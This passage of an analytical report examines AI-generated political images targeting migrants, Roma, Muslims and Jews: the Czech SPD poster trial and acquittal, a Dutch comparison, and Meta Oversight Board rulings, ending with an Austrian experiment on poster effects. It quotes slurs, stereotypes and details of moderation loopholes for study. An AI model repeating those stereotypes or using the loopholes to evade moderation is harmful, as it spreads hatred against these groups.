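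The other poster shows two Roma boys smoking. In the text, the boys say they are told to go to school but their parents don't care, followed by a demand for support "only for families where children attend school". Most Czech Roma are citizens, so this poster has nothing to do with immigration.

Reports differ on which pictures AI generated. Brno Daily (2024) and *Czech lower house strips Tomio Okamura of immunity* (2025), from Romea.cz, a news site about Roma, mention AI only for the picture of the boys. Petrů (2026), in *SPD podněcovalo nenávist, uznal soud. Hnutí má zaplatit třímilionovou pokutu*, mentions it only for the picture of the man with the knife. AI most likely generated both, because SPD officials told the police that they couldn't remember who had commissioned "the posters", in the plural, from AI, according to Týden.cz's *Soud uložil SPD třímilionový peněžitý trest za nenávistné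 předvolební plakáty* (2026). None of these reports names the image generator.

The sources also disagree about which election the posters were for. *Czech parliament shields PM, speaker from trials* (2026), a story in The Standard from the news agency AFP, calls the knife picture a poster for the European election, and Romea.cz lists that election alongside the regional and Senate ones. The courts and the Czech news agency ČTK name only the regional and Senate elections of September 2024. They are probably right, because Czechs had voted in the European election in early June and the earliest known ruling on the campaign dates from July. The slogan's mention of the EU pact may have caused the confusion.

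### Attempts to stop the campaign

SPD ran in most regions with two smaller parties, Tricolour and PRO. Voters in several regions asked the courts to ban the coalition's posters before the election, and the lawyer Pavla Krejčí represented them.

The regional court in Brno (Krajský soud v Brně, 2024) rejected one of these requests on 15 August, five weeks before the vote, without deciding whether the poster was racist. Czech courts have only the powers that statutes give them, and in election matters these cover voter lists, candidate registration, the validity of a vote and the loss of a seat. The law on regional elections requires an honest and fair campaign but provides no penalty for breaking this rule and no power to ban a poster.

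The judges in Brno took most of their reasoning from a Prague court, including its view that voters are the primary judges of a campaign. A voter who disliked the poster could campaign against it. The Prague court had also urged the coalition to reconsider its style, saying it could surely discuss migration in a less problematic way. The Brno judges added that anyone could report a crime, such as incitement to racial hatred, to the police.

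Krejčí's clients then turned to the Constitutional Court. The court told one of them that she should have gone to the Supreme Administrative Court first, but Krejčí told Brno Daily that no such appeal was admissible in the South Bohemian case. Romea.cz's *Czech Constitutional Court says it is not the venue to take action* (2024) appeared on 20 September, after voting had begun. Two weeks earlier, SPD had displayed its banners on Wenceslas Square in central Prague.

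After the election, a voter asked the regional court in Ústí nad Labem to strip two of the coalition's candidates of their seats on the Liberec regional council. The court could do this only if the campaign had broken the law in a way that grossly influenced the result. It compared the combined 11,828 votes that SPD and Tricolour had won running separately in 2020 with the 5,875 they won together in 2024. Turnout was only slightly lower. The judges concluded that the campaign had apparently won the coalition no new voters.

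This comparison covers one region and cannot separate the effect of the posters from the effects of everything else that happened in four years. It was enough for the legal question, but it did not address the voter's main complaint that the campaign had poisoned the atmosphere in society. A poster can make people more hostile to Roma without making them vote for SPD. The judges called the campaign "aggressive" at the least, and wrote that many voters might find it shameful or insulting.

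The Constitutional Court later rejected a complaint against a ruling by the regional court in Ostrava. The Supreme Administrative Court compared SPD's portrayal of migrants to the way Nazi and communist propaganda had portrayed other races and classes, but it rejected a Central Bohemian voter's complaint because she had not shown a gross influence on the election result. A press report dates this ruling to 31 October 2025, a few weeks after a parliamentary election, so it may concern SPD's next campaign rather than the 2024 posters.

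### Okamura's immunity

Others filed criminal complaints, as the Brno judges had suggested. Jiří Pospíšil, a politician from the conservative party TOP 09, filed one over the campaign. Romea, the organisation that runs Romea.cz, and several Roma public figures filed another over the picture of the boys.

The police concluded that both posters were racist and incited hatred. On 7 January 2025 they asked the lower house of parliament to lift Okamura's immunity, and in February 81 of the 143 members present voted to do so. The governing parties and the opposition Pirates voted in favour, while SPD and ANO, the party of the former prime minister Andrej Babiš, voted against. Okamura called the advertisements "allegories" and told the press that he now faced three years in prison for an advertisement he described as truthful.

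In August 2025 the state attorney for Prague 1 indicted both Okamura and SPD. According to Chochola's summary of the indictment in *Právo na víkend*, the attorney argued that the posters aroused hateful attitudes towards dark-skinned migrants and the Roma minority.

Okamura was re-elected in the parliamentary election that October, which renewed his immunity. SPD joined a coalition government under Babiš, and Okamura became speaker of the house that had to decide whether the courts could try him. On 5 March 2026 the house refused to allow the trial, with 104 members voting against it. The same day it refused to let the courts try Babiš, who faces charges of fraud over an EU subsidy. Critics suspected the two men of agreeing to protect each other, though the coalition's 108 members would have had reason to shield their leaders without a deal.

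Both votes largely followed party lines, so Okamura can cite the first as evidence of political prosecution, and his opponents the second as evidence of political protection. The refusal to lift immunity covered only Okamura, since a party has none. The court therefore separated the two cases and tried SPD without its leader.

### The conviction

The District Court for Prague 1 found SPD guilty on 3 June 2026 and fined it 3 million crowns, roughly €120,000. Judge Ivana Tichá distinguished between having an opinion and how a person expresses it. She faulted the campaign for setting the two groups against the rest of the population as "us versus them". In her view, such polarisation increases fear and sometimes envy, which then lead to hatred.

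As an example of the danger, Tichá mentioned Jaromír Balda, an SPD supporter and the first Czech convicted of a terrorist attack. In 2017 he felled trees onto railway tracks so that people would blame Muslims. Tichá said SPD's campaign against migrants had influenced him. His case shows that anti-migrant agitation can contribute to violence, but he acted seven years before the posters appeared.

The prosecutor, David Jachnický, had asked for half a million crowns more. He argued that SPD wanted power, influence and the money that comes with them, and that hatred in Nazi Germany had also begun with words. Tichá chose a sum near the bottom of the legal range and called the penalty educational. She based it on the 40 million crowns SPD receives from the state each year, and the fine would have cost the party about four weeks of that income. She could not have banned SPD, because only the Supreme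 Administrative Court can dissolve a party.

SPD's lawyer, Adam Batuna, said the posters were about real problems: poor integration of migrants, illegal migration, and benefits for people who don't send their children to school. Okamura told reporters that the party had not been "targeting racial motives" and accused the judge of preparing her verdict in advance. President Petr Pavel said that incitement to hatred has no place in politics and that everyone must respect the court's decision.

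### The acquittal and the appeal to the Supreme Court

On 1 September the Municipal Court in Prague overturned the conviction. The panel's chair, Judge Monika Křikavová, agreed that the posters were simplistic, sometimes provocative and on the edge of good taste, but said that such language is typical of election campaigns and that a democratic state must be confident enough to tolerate it, according to Respekt's *Odvolací soud rozhodl, že SPD svými předvolebními plakáty nespáchalo žádný trestný čin* (2026).

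| | District Court for Prague 1, June | Municipal Court in Prague, September |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Guilty of incitement to hatred | Not guilty of this or any other offence |
| Man with the knife | Sets migrants against everyone else | Symbol and value judgment on EU migration policy and the risks that some people associate with it |
| Roma boys | Sets Roma against everyone else | Political opinion on how to solve a pressing social problem |
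| Provocative style | Can turn a lawful opinion into a crime | Normal in a campaign |
| Effect on the public | Fear and envy, which lead to hatred | Something a confident democracy can bear |

Křikavová stressed that the court was not judging whether SPD's views on migration or welfare were right. Batuna went further, telling journalists that the way you criticise someone can never be criminal in a democratic society. Czech courts have never accepted that. In 2020 SPD's former secretary, Jaroslav Staník, lost his last appeal against a conviction for incitement to hatred. He had called in the parliament building for homosexuals, Roma and Jews to be gassed.

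Okamura said the verdict showed that his own prosecution would end too, according to Týden.cz's *Okamura míní, že osvobození SPD předznamenává ukončení jeho trestního stíhání* (2026). But on 9 November the supreme state attorney, Lenka Bradáčová, announced that she had appealed to the Supreme Court.

Domácí Politika's *Osvobození SPD kvůli plakátům napadla Bradáčová u Nejvyššího soudu* (2026) reports that Bradáčová considers the case borderline and understands both courts' arguments. She wants the Supreme Court to define the boundary between a controversial campaign and a hate crime, because two lower courts cannot settle it. If the Supreme Court agrees with the prosecution, it can overturn the acquittal and send the case back for a new hearing, so the fine would not be reinstated immediately.

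### How the judgments fit the offence

Section 356 of the Czech criminal code punishes anyone who publicly incites hatred against a nation, race, ethnic group, religion, class or other group of people, or incites others to restrict the rights of its members. The penalty is higher if the offender uses the media or a public computer network. Giving offence is not a crime in itself, as Zahradnicek-Haas (2026) points out in *EXPLAINED*. A separate provision covers public defamation of a nation, race or ethnic group.

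The dispute is about whether the posters incited hatred. They were indisputably public, and the groups fit the wording of the offence, since Roma are an ethnic group and migrants can count as an "other group".

The offence requires incitement to hatred, but Tichá described the posters as arousing fear and envy, which later turn into hatred. This is psychologically plausible, but parties that campaign against the rich also divide people into "us" and "them" and make some voters envious. If polarisation were enough for the offence, a prosecutor could charge a large part of the political spectrum.

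Czech law also requires intent for this offence, but knowing that hatred may result and accepting it counts as intent. Jachnický's account of the motive doesn't quite establish intent. A party that wants votes and state funding may well accept hatred as a result, even if it doesn't want it.

The prosecution has a stronger argument than the one Tichá stressed. It has always maintained that the hatred comes from the posters together with what SPD politicians said about them. According to Domácí Politika, those statements linked all migrants with the danger of violent attacks and described Roma as a whole as living antisocially. Claims about every member of a group are easier to distinguish from ordinary criticism than an "us versus them" atmosphere is. Meta's Facebook rules restrict some such generalisations whether or not they stir up hatred, but a Czech court must find incitement to convict.

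Křikavová's reasoning also has a weak point. A value judgment is an opinion that can't be proved true or false. The distinction between value judgments and statements of fact is important in disputes about reputation, where a false statement of fact can be decisive. But incitement to hatred doesn't depend on falsehood, because opinions alone can stir up hatred.

Her description of the man with the knife as a symbol could support either the prosecution or the defence. SPD had made nearly the same argument in Liberec in 2024, when it called the picture an allegory that opposed EU policy and had nothing to do with race. A symbolic attacker has to stand for something beyond one man and his crime. If he stands for the people whom the pact would let in, the poster portrays all of them as killers, as the prosecution argues. If he stands only for a security risk that some voters see in the policy,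 the poster is a crude but ordinary warning. The plural "surgeons" favours the first reading, and the line about the pact favours the second.

The judge's description fits the text of the Roma poster better than its picture. Making benefits depend on school attendance is a political proposal that would apply to every family, and the text never mentions Roma. If SPD had pictured two blond boys, the proposal would have been the same, but the poster would not have singled out a minority. In Liberec, SPD said that this part of the campaign was about places with poor, badly educated populations. Many Roma live in such places, but SPD could have described most of the children there in words, without referring to their looks. The picture suggests that missing school is a Roma habit. Petrů recalls that in 2014 Okamura described a wartime camp for Roma, at Lety, as a mere labour camp for the work-shy.

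Křikavová's point about the role of a criminal court is the best reason for the acquittal. Roman Joch, a political philosopher, called the posters vulgar and offensive but argued on Czech Radio that political speech needs especially strong protection, because voters must be free to criticise the government and demand change. A conviction for polarisation would also set a precedent that later coalitions would be tempted to use to weaken their rivals. The Institute for the Danube Region and Central Europe, a think tank, described the posters as "overtly racist and biased" and asked whether they might be a crime.

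In a June 2026 survey by Czech Radio and the polling institute CVVM, a majority of Czechs thought that freedom of expression should have limits, for instance where speech encourages hatred. SPD's supporters were among the most opposed to limits.

### What AI had to do with it

Neither judge gave any weight to the use of AI in the reasons that the press reported. This follows from the offence, which covers public incitement to hatred however the offender makes the picture.

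AI came up in the trial only when the court considered who had made the posters. SPD's representative at the trial, Lenka Burgetová, declined to testify, and other officials had told the police they could not recall who had designed the campaign. Tichá read out a statement in which Radim Fiala, who leads SPD's members of parliament, said the party's leadership had not discussed this campaign, only general themes such as the migration pact and expensive beer.

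Because the picture was generated, investigators had no photographer, man posing with a knife or parents of the two boys to question, as they would have had with an ordinary poster. They could question only the people who wrote the prompt and approved the result, and nobody remembered who they were. This did not protect SPD in June, when Tichá convicted the party as an organisation.

The prompt could have helped to show intent by revealing whether someone asked for dark skin or the generator added it by default. Even if the generator added it, that would hardly clear the party, which saw the picture before putting it up across the country.

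The two boys in the pictures were AI-generated, so no one in them could sue. If they had been real boys photographed without permission, their family could have sued over privacy and reputation without proving incitement to hatred. Roma who felt insulted by the pictures had to rely on the state attorney.

### Wilders' picture

Geert Wilders' picture of a young blonde woman beside an older one in a headscarf raised similar questions in the Netherlands, but no court has tried him for it. Dutch prosecutors considered more offences than the Czech ones charged, because Dutch law makes it a crime to insult a group as well as to incite hatred against it. They dropped the case because the picture could be interpreted in different ways.

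SPD's knife poster leaves much less room for interpretation than the Dutch image of a frowning woman in a headscarf. The woman is not shown doing anything wrong, and viewers may disagree about whether she represents Muslims, Labour voters or a gloomy future. The man on SPD's poster is covered in blood and plainly a killer, so the argument in Prague was about how many people he represented. If the Dutch prosecutors' reasoning applied to SPD, it would probably favour the Roma poster more than the knife poster, because the Roma poster's text contains a real proposal about benefits.

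A Dutch appeal court could still order a prosecution at the request of the organisations that complained, and the Czech state attorney is asking a higher court to intervene.

Dutch courts have convicted Wilders before, for something he said. In 2014 he asked a crowd of supporters in The Hague whether they wanted more or fewer Moroccans, and when they chanted "fewer", he promised to arrange it. An appeal court found him guilty in 2020 of insulting a group, but imposed no penalty and acquitted him of inciting hatred and discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict a year later. He named the group himself in that speech, whereas the only words in his 2025 picture are the initials of two parties, and viewers have to work out from a headscarf and a frown whom he means.

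## Facebook: five images before Meta's Oversight Board

Moderators at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also have to decide whom a picture attacks, but they apply the company's rules instead of criminal law. Between April 2025 and June 2026, the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions, ruled on five images directed at migrants, Muslims, Black people or Jews. Meta had left all five on Facebook. The Board overturned all five decisions, although Meta had already admitted its mistake in the last case.

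Meta created and funds the Board. The company has promised at least $35 million a year through 2027, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Users can appeal to the Board after Meta rejects their complaint. Five members prepare each full decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post but can reject the general recommendations that accompany it.

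### Whom the policy protects

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids "direct attacks" on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, national origin or religion. It generally allows attacks on ideas and institutions, so a user may condemn Islam or the EU's migration pact in terms that would break the rules if aimed at Muslims.

The policy has two tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious attacks: comparisons to vermin or devils, claims that a group are murderers or sexual predators, slurs, and stereotypes historically linked to violence, such as the claim that Jews control the media. Tier 2 covers insults, including accusations of less serious crimes, and calls to exclude a group. Meta protects migrants, refugees and asylum seekers only under Tier 1 because it wants to leave room for criticism of immigration policy.

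On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened the policy and dropped the name "Hate Speech". It moved accusations of theft and similar crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2, so the policy no longer protected migrants against them. It also deleted the statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence. Meta added that people sometimes use insulting language when they discuss topics such as immigration, and that the policy allows for this. According to internal examples described by The Intercept (2025), Meta still banned calling all Syrian refugees rodents but let users call immigrants filthy and compare them to excrement.

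Meta also changed its instructions to moderators, which distinguish claims about what a group is from claims about what it does. Moderators should still remove "Muslims are killers", but since January 2025 they should leave up "Muslims kill".

| Claim about a whole group | About Muslims, now | About migrants, now | About migrants, before January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are cockroaches | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
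| They are murderers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| They murder people | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| They are thieves | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| They are dirty | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep them out | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

Tier 1 doesn't apply to attacks on less than half of a group, so "most migrants are rapists" breaks the rule but "some migrants are rapists" does not. Moderators are told to leave a post up if they can't tell how much of the group it refers to, an instruction the public policy doesn't mention. The policy also exempts groups described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes, so it doesn't protect the particular men who committed an assault. Both exemptions were still in the text in November 2026.

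The five images were very different in reach, and the Board judged them under different rules.

| Image | Posted | Views | Rule the Board applied | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish meme of Donald Tusk and a Black man | Before the European election of June 2024 | About 170,000 | Slurs | Yes |
| German picture of a blonde woman and a stop sign | Before the same election | About 9,000 | Calling a group sexual predators | Yes |
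| Giant white man chasing Muslim men | 4 August 2024 | Under 1,000 | Threats of violence, from a separate policy | None recorded |
| Four Muslim men chasing a toddler | 31 July 2024 | Over 1,000 | Calling a group violent criminals | None recorded |
| Jewish man laughing with the devil | November 2025 | Not given | Harmful stereotypes | None recorded |

### A slur and a joke about "specialists"

The Polish meme is the only one of the five that nobody described as AI-made. Confederation, a far-right alliance, posted it on its official page. It shows Prime Minister Donald Tusk looking into a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. In the text, Tusk apparently asks whoever is behind the door whether they voted for Platform, his party, and says he has "brought the murzyn from the immigration pact". In the caption, Confederation asked people to vote for it to stop "uncontrolled immigration".

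*Murzyn* is an old Polish word for a Black person. Meta told the Board that it had considered adding the word to its list of slurs in 2023 and decided against it. The company regarded the word as historically neutral, though some people use it with contempt, and feared that a ban would also affect similar words.

The majority disagreed, according to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). The word once also meant a slave, and it appears in sayings that imply Black people are inferior or unclean. The Polish Language Council advised against its public use in 2020, and the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive. The majority gave particular weight to the view of Black people in Poland that the word is harmful. A minority of members replied that an offensive word is not necessarily a slur under Meta's definition, which refers to words that "inherently"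 create exclusion and intimidation. They wanted evidence that the word had been, and still was, part of how people inflict discrimination and violence.

The majority added that the meme would have been acceptable without the slur. With the word "migrant" in its place, the picture would still have used a Black man's appearance to stand for an EU law on asylum.

The German post came from a page that described itself as opposed to left-leaning groups. Its picture, apparently AI-generated, shows a blonde, blue-eyed woman holding up her hand in front of a stop sign and the German flag. The text tells people to stop coming to Germany because, thanks to the Green Party's immigration policy, the country needs no more "gang rape specialists". Like "surgeons" on the Czech poster, "specialists" seems to mock the argument that the country needs skilled immigrants. The address of an article titled "Non-German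 suspects in gang rapes" on the German parliament's website appears below the text in much smaller type.

The picture shows no immigrants, so the case depended on how to read one sentence. Meta thought it was unclear whether the sentence meant all, most or some migrants, and it leaves posts up when the meaning is unclear. The Board's majority concluded that the sentence described immigrants in general, because it had no qualifier such as "some" or "too many".

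The text could mean that people should stay away because they are rapists, which insults everyone who comes. It could also mean that there are rapists among the newcomers and Germany has enough of them already, which insults an unknown share of them. The small print doesn't settle which meaning was intended. It gives the address of an article that, as the dissenting members noted, carefully discusses why immigrants may be over-represented in the statistics. But the address wasn't a working link, and most readers would have seen only the article's title.

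The Board's majority wanted Meta to reverse its instruction for unclear cases, so that moderators would treat "immigrants are gang rapists" as an attack on the whole group unless the user made clear that it referred to less than half.

### The case for leaving both posts up

The dissenting members thought that neither post broke Meta's rules. They also thought that Meta should remove such posts only when they are likely to lead to imminent violence, discrimination or hostility, and that these posts did not meet that standard. Confederation asked people to vote, the German page joined a debate about immigration and crime, and neither told anyone to harm or harass a migrant.

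The dissenters objected mainly to the majority's idea of cumulative harm, that repeated slurs and claims about rapists make discrimination and violence more likely even if no single post does. They called this idea so "elastic" that it gives up on showing cause and effect. This is a serious objection. If a post need not cause harm itself, its author can never show that it is harmless, because every unpleasant post adds a little to the total. A company could use the same reasoning against harsh posts about bankers or the police.

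The argument is even stronger during an election campaign, because voters need to know what parties think. The dissenters gave this more weight than the majority did. A Polish voter who sees the meme learns that Confederation campaigns with a word many people consider racist, and may vote against the party because of it. If Meta removes the meme, a private company has decided what voters may know about a party, and the party can tell its supporters that it was censored. The dissenters also objected that the proposed new rule would force ordinary users to qualify what they write, and said Meta has milder tools than removal.

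The majority answered that Meta, unlike a court investigating a crime after the fact, works in real time and knows little about each post, so it would act too late if it waited until violence was imminent. It added that hateful posts may limit free speech by driving migrants and other people who aren't white out of the debate, and that labels and warning screens would not prevent this. The majority also thought that both users could have made their point without the slur or the generalisation, and suggested that Meta warn people before they post. In a 12-week period in 2023, users whom Meta warned that a post might break the rules deleted it more than 20 per cent of the time.

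The evidence of harm in the decision is fairly weak. Experts told the Board that anti-immigrant rhetoric in Germany "may have contributed" to attacks, and that vigilante groups in Poland had used social media to organise patrols against foreigners. Neither claim shows what effect a meme like Confederation's has. But the dissenters' standard would protect a post comparing Jews to rats whenever violence was unlikely, which few people would accept. Meta has long banned such posts without requiring proof that they will hurt anyone.

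The decision came in April 2025, about ten months after the election. By then, any harm or benefit the posts could have had for voters had happened.

### Two pictures from the British riots

The Board published its decision on the British posts the same day. After the murder of three girls in Southport on 29 July 2024, false posts claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The killer was a British 17-year-old. Protests took place in 28 cities and towns, and many turned into riots in which people attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers.

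One of the two pictures shows a giant, angry white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several smaller Muslim men. The text includes the time and place of a protest in Newcastle on 10 August and the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough". The caption reads, "Here we go again." Meta found a call to attend a gathering but no threat or target, and said it seeks to protect political speech around protests.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) rejects this reading. The post appeared after several days of riots against Muslims and immigrants, which people had organised with the same hashtag. In that context, a picture of a white man hunting Muslims, with a date and a meeting point, was a call to continue the violence. The text alone would have looked like an ordinary protest notice, because only the picture showed violence and its target.

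The other picture, apparently the one described in the first section, shows four bearded Muslim men, one with a knife, running after a crying blond toddler in a Union Jack T-shirt outside Parliament as a plane flies towards Big Ben. The Facebook caption included the words "Wake up" and the logo of an influential anti-immigrant account.

Meta accepted that a picture attacking all or most Muslims as violent criminals would break its rules, but it interpreted this one as a "qualified statement" about the man or men whom rumours had wrongly accused of the Southport stabbings. The Board compared the picture with the event, in which one attacker murdered three girls in Southport. The picture instead shows four attackers and a little boy in London. The plane recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had nothing to do with Southport. The Board concluded that the picture portrays Muslims in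 general as terrorists and a danger to British children, and called it a "very clear example of a dehumanizing trope". It added that even if the picture had shown a single man, Meta would have been using an anti-Muslim rumour as a reason to permit an anti-Muslim picture.

The plane is the strongest of these details, because it has no place in a picture about a stabbing and makes sense only as a reference to terrorism by Muslims. The number of men matters less, because propaganda seldom reproduces an event exactly, and two days after the murders many viewers would have thought of Southport however many men the picture showed.

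No dissent appears in this decision, perhaps partly because the Board found a risk of "likely and imminent harm" in all the British posts, the threshold the dissenters in the Polish and German cases had demanded. The majority and the dissenters disagree about posts that appear when there are no riots.

The Board also ruled on a third British post, a text-only one that called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Meta's automated systems had approved all three posts, and no human had looked at any of them until the Board took up the cases. Meta's staff then removed the text post and kept both pictures. According to LBC, Meta removed 24,000 other posts from Facebook and Instagram for violence and incitement during the riots, and 12,000 for hate speech.

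### The Jewish man and the devil

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a digitally made picture of a red, horned figure with sharp teeth, facing an old, bearded man who wears a kippah and a jacket with a Star of David on it. Both have their hands clasped and seem to be laughing. The caption claims that Jews enable every evil force on the planet and blackmail politicians and the media. The user who reported the post called the picture AI-generated, and this is the only evidence that it was.

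Meta first left the post up, then removed it when the Board asked about it. On 11 June 2026, the Board published a summary decision, a short form for cases in which Meta concedes. A smaller panel issues these decisions, and they set no precedent. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, the post broke the rule against harmful stereotypes, whose examples include claims that Jews control political or media institutions. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) gives the same reason.

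That ground comes from the caption. Meta's policy forbids comparing people to devils, but the image shows the man enjoying a devil's company, so a moderator checking the list of forbidden comparisons might not find one that fits. Most people who know the history of antisemitism would not need the caption, because Christian art linked Jews with the devil for centuries.

Meta had made a similar mistake before. The Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024) concerns a caricature of a Jewish man holding a music box labelled "media", with a monkey labelled "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on his shoulder. Meta left the image up even though the words were in the picture itself, then reversed its decision after the Board asked about it.

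### A picture has no "some" or "most"

The Board blamed Meta's mistakes on guidance written mainly for text. It described moderators working through a checklist and looking for single elements, which "ignores how visual imagery works". Meta's rules themselves are part of the problem, because at least three of their distinctions depend on grammar.

Meta's rule depends on the difference between "some migrants are murderers" and "most migrants are murderers", which is hard to apply to a picture. A picture of a man with a knife may be about him, a few men like him or everyone who looks like him, and no detail of the drawing can express "some". The number of men drawn doesn't settle this either, because a picture of a hundred men isn't necessarily about most migrants.

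A writer can also distinguish between "they kill" and "they are killers". Since January 2025, moderators have had to leave up statements of the first kind. Pictures mostly show people doing things, so a picture of a stabbing is closer to "they kill". To express a permanent trait, an artist has to use symbols, such as horns, rat tails or a plane heading for a tower. The Board said the January changes did not affect its ruling on the four men, but warned that the distinction causes "significant confusion", since both kinds of sentence can dehumanise a group.

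Finally, the exemption for people who have committed violent crimes requires moderators to know which people a post refers to. An invented face can't refer to anyone unless a caption or headline links it to a case.

Meta's instruction to leave unclear posts up therefore protects nearly every picture without an explicit caption. But the Board's alternative would remove too much. If moderators had to remove every attack that didn't clearly refer to less than half of a group, a picture of a dark-skinned man with a knife would break the rule unless words were added to limit it. The rule would apply to the Czech knife poster, but also to a newspaper's drawing of a single robbery shared without the article. The Board's own examples, such as adding "some", work only for sentences.

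The League's crime pictures would probably stay up under either version of the rules. Each appeared under a headline about a particular offender, and the rules allow attacks on offenders. Moderators judge one post at a time, so they would not consider what the party's dozens of such pictures suggest together. Other images in this report don't count as attacks at all. Maximilian Krah's picture of an endless column of people on a country path contains no accusation of a crime. Showing people as a faceless mass is a form of dehumanisation, but Meta's list covers only comparisons with animals, germs and subhuman beings.

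The details that decided the case of the four men suggest how a rule for pictures could work. A moderator could ask whether the picture matches a particular event, whether it includes symbols of terrorism, and whether the victim stands for a whole nation, as a toddler in a flag does. These questions are better than looking for a qualifier such as "some", which a picture can't contain. But propagandists could adapt by showing one attacker, adding the right town and leaving out the plane.

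### How Meta answered

The Board recommended that Meta develop criteria for deciding when a picture accuses a group of serious crimes. Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) concedes that its guidance "does not explicitly outline visual indicators for criminality". Meta said it would assess whether it could add some and test their effects. It warned that a complete list might be hard to write, because people also share such images for legitimate reasons.

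By November 2026 the public policy still had no such criteria, only the earlier wording that the rules apply to content "in written or visual form". The Board had asked Meta to change its internal instructions, and Meta may have done so. In a progress report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 34 of the Board's policy recommendations as in progress and six as complete.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* states that the company has committed to implementing 80 per cent of the Board's recommendations or to exploring whether it can. That figure therefore includes promises to explore, such as the one about visual criteria. The Board was less satisfied, noting in its decision on the devil picture that 73 recommendations were still in progress in May 2026, some of them since 2023. Meta had also declined to track how common antisemitic and anti-Muslim content is, citing limited resources.

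Meta refused outright to reverse its instruction on unclear cases. In its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), also updated in June 2025, the company argued that a reversal would restrict legitimate speech and place "an undue expectation on users to explain their positions". The dissenting members made nearly the same argument. Meta gives "lots of" as an example of a phrase it allows, so a user can accuse lots of migrants of rape. The company said it would provide no further updates on this recommendation.

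Meta was more open to the Board's other recommendations. It started its process for deciding whether *murzyn* is a slur and promised to involve outside groups earlier when it reviews its slur lists. The Board had also asked Meta to find out how the January changes affect immigrants and refugees. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider the request.

### The same dispute in 2026

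The consequences of Meta's refusal became clear in September 2026, when the Board ruled on an apparently AI-made video of a real Labour councillor in Scotland. In it, she seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) defends leaving the video up on the grounds that it was about "some refugees", not all or most of them. The company also thought the video was meant to be funny and needed no AI label.

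In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board's majority read "they" as refugees in general and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserves more protection. The video does attack the councillor by making her look indifferent to rape, but it also attacks refugees, because the joke works only for viewers who already associate them with rape.

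Most members also thought the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label if it had not broken the rule on hateful conduct. Some preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video as misinformation. The councillor had reported the video herself, but as a public figure she had less protection under Meta's rules on bullying. No human at Meta reviewed her report or her appeal.

Two days before that ruling, the Board announced a case in which Meta had made the opposite mistake. A Ukrainian user had mocked public outrage about African migrants and written that his country would be lucky to have them. He blamed decades of bad policy for Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". His picture showed Ukrainian soldiers, displaced people and Africans carrying luggage. The post received about 76,000 views. Meta's automated systems removed it for comparing people to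 insects and rejected his appeal.

According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026), Meta's specialists called the removal an error when the Board asked about it, because the sentence described some Ukrainians' behaviour, not their nature. The Board had criticised this distinction in the British cases, and here it worked in favour of a man who was defending migrants.

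## Experiments on how such images affect viewers

Researchers can partly test the question of cumulative harm that divided members of Meta's Oversight Board. Writers on AI-made pictures of migrants often merge the claims that many people see the pictures, that the pictures make viewers more hostile to migrants, and that they win votes. EDMO, for example, describes the technique as a way of "boosting engagement and mobilizing the electorate". There is good evidence that some of the pictures reach large audiences, mixed evidence that pictures of this kind change attitudes, and almost none that they change votes.

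### Reach

In the German collection of 883 posts, calls for remigration did especially well, although many posts got few likes. EUobserver reports that in a Dutch election campaign, AI-generated political posts on Facebook had about 23 times the median engagement of other posts. On TikTok, posts without AI did better.

These figures don't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the pages that post them. A page that posts little except attacks on immigrants may have more engaged followers than a party's official account, whether or not it uses AI. Engagement also includes responses from people who object, as happened with the League's image of a pregnant man. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found only a limited correlation between how widely an AI-made item had spread in Britain and its apparent potential for harm.

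### An experiment with anti-Muslim posters

Much of the evidence on attitudes comes from Austria, where Jörg Matthes, Desirée Schmuck and others at the University of Vienna have tested posters in the style of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The posters were not made with AI, but few people mistake an election poster for a news photograph, so the results should apply fairly well to glossy AI pictures and less well to fakes that pass as real.

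For *Voting "Against Islamization"?* (2019), Schmuck and Matthes recruited 230 Austrians in December 2016 and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw three anti-Muslim posters adapted from real FPÖ material and three ordinary posters from the conservative People's Party. The control group saw the same People's Party posters and three commercial advertisements. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups must come from the posters or from chance.

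The researchers then measured participants' automatic reactions by showing them a silhouette of a Muslim or non-Muslim person or object for 80 milliseconds, followed by a Chinese character, and asking whether the character looked pleasant. People's feelings about the silhouette tend to influence how they judge the character, even when they try to ignore the silhouette. Participants also answered seven questions about Muslims and rated how likely they were ever to vote for the FPÖ, both on scales from 1 to 7.

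The anti-Muslim posters affected people's automatic reactions. Both groups liked the characters less after seeing Muslim silhouettes, but the gap was 12 percentage points wider (about one and a half of the twelve characters) among those who had seen the posters. This group's stated attitudes to Muslims were 0.27 points more negative, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance. The posters had no direct effect on voting intention.

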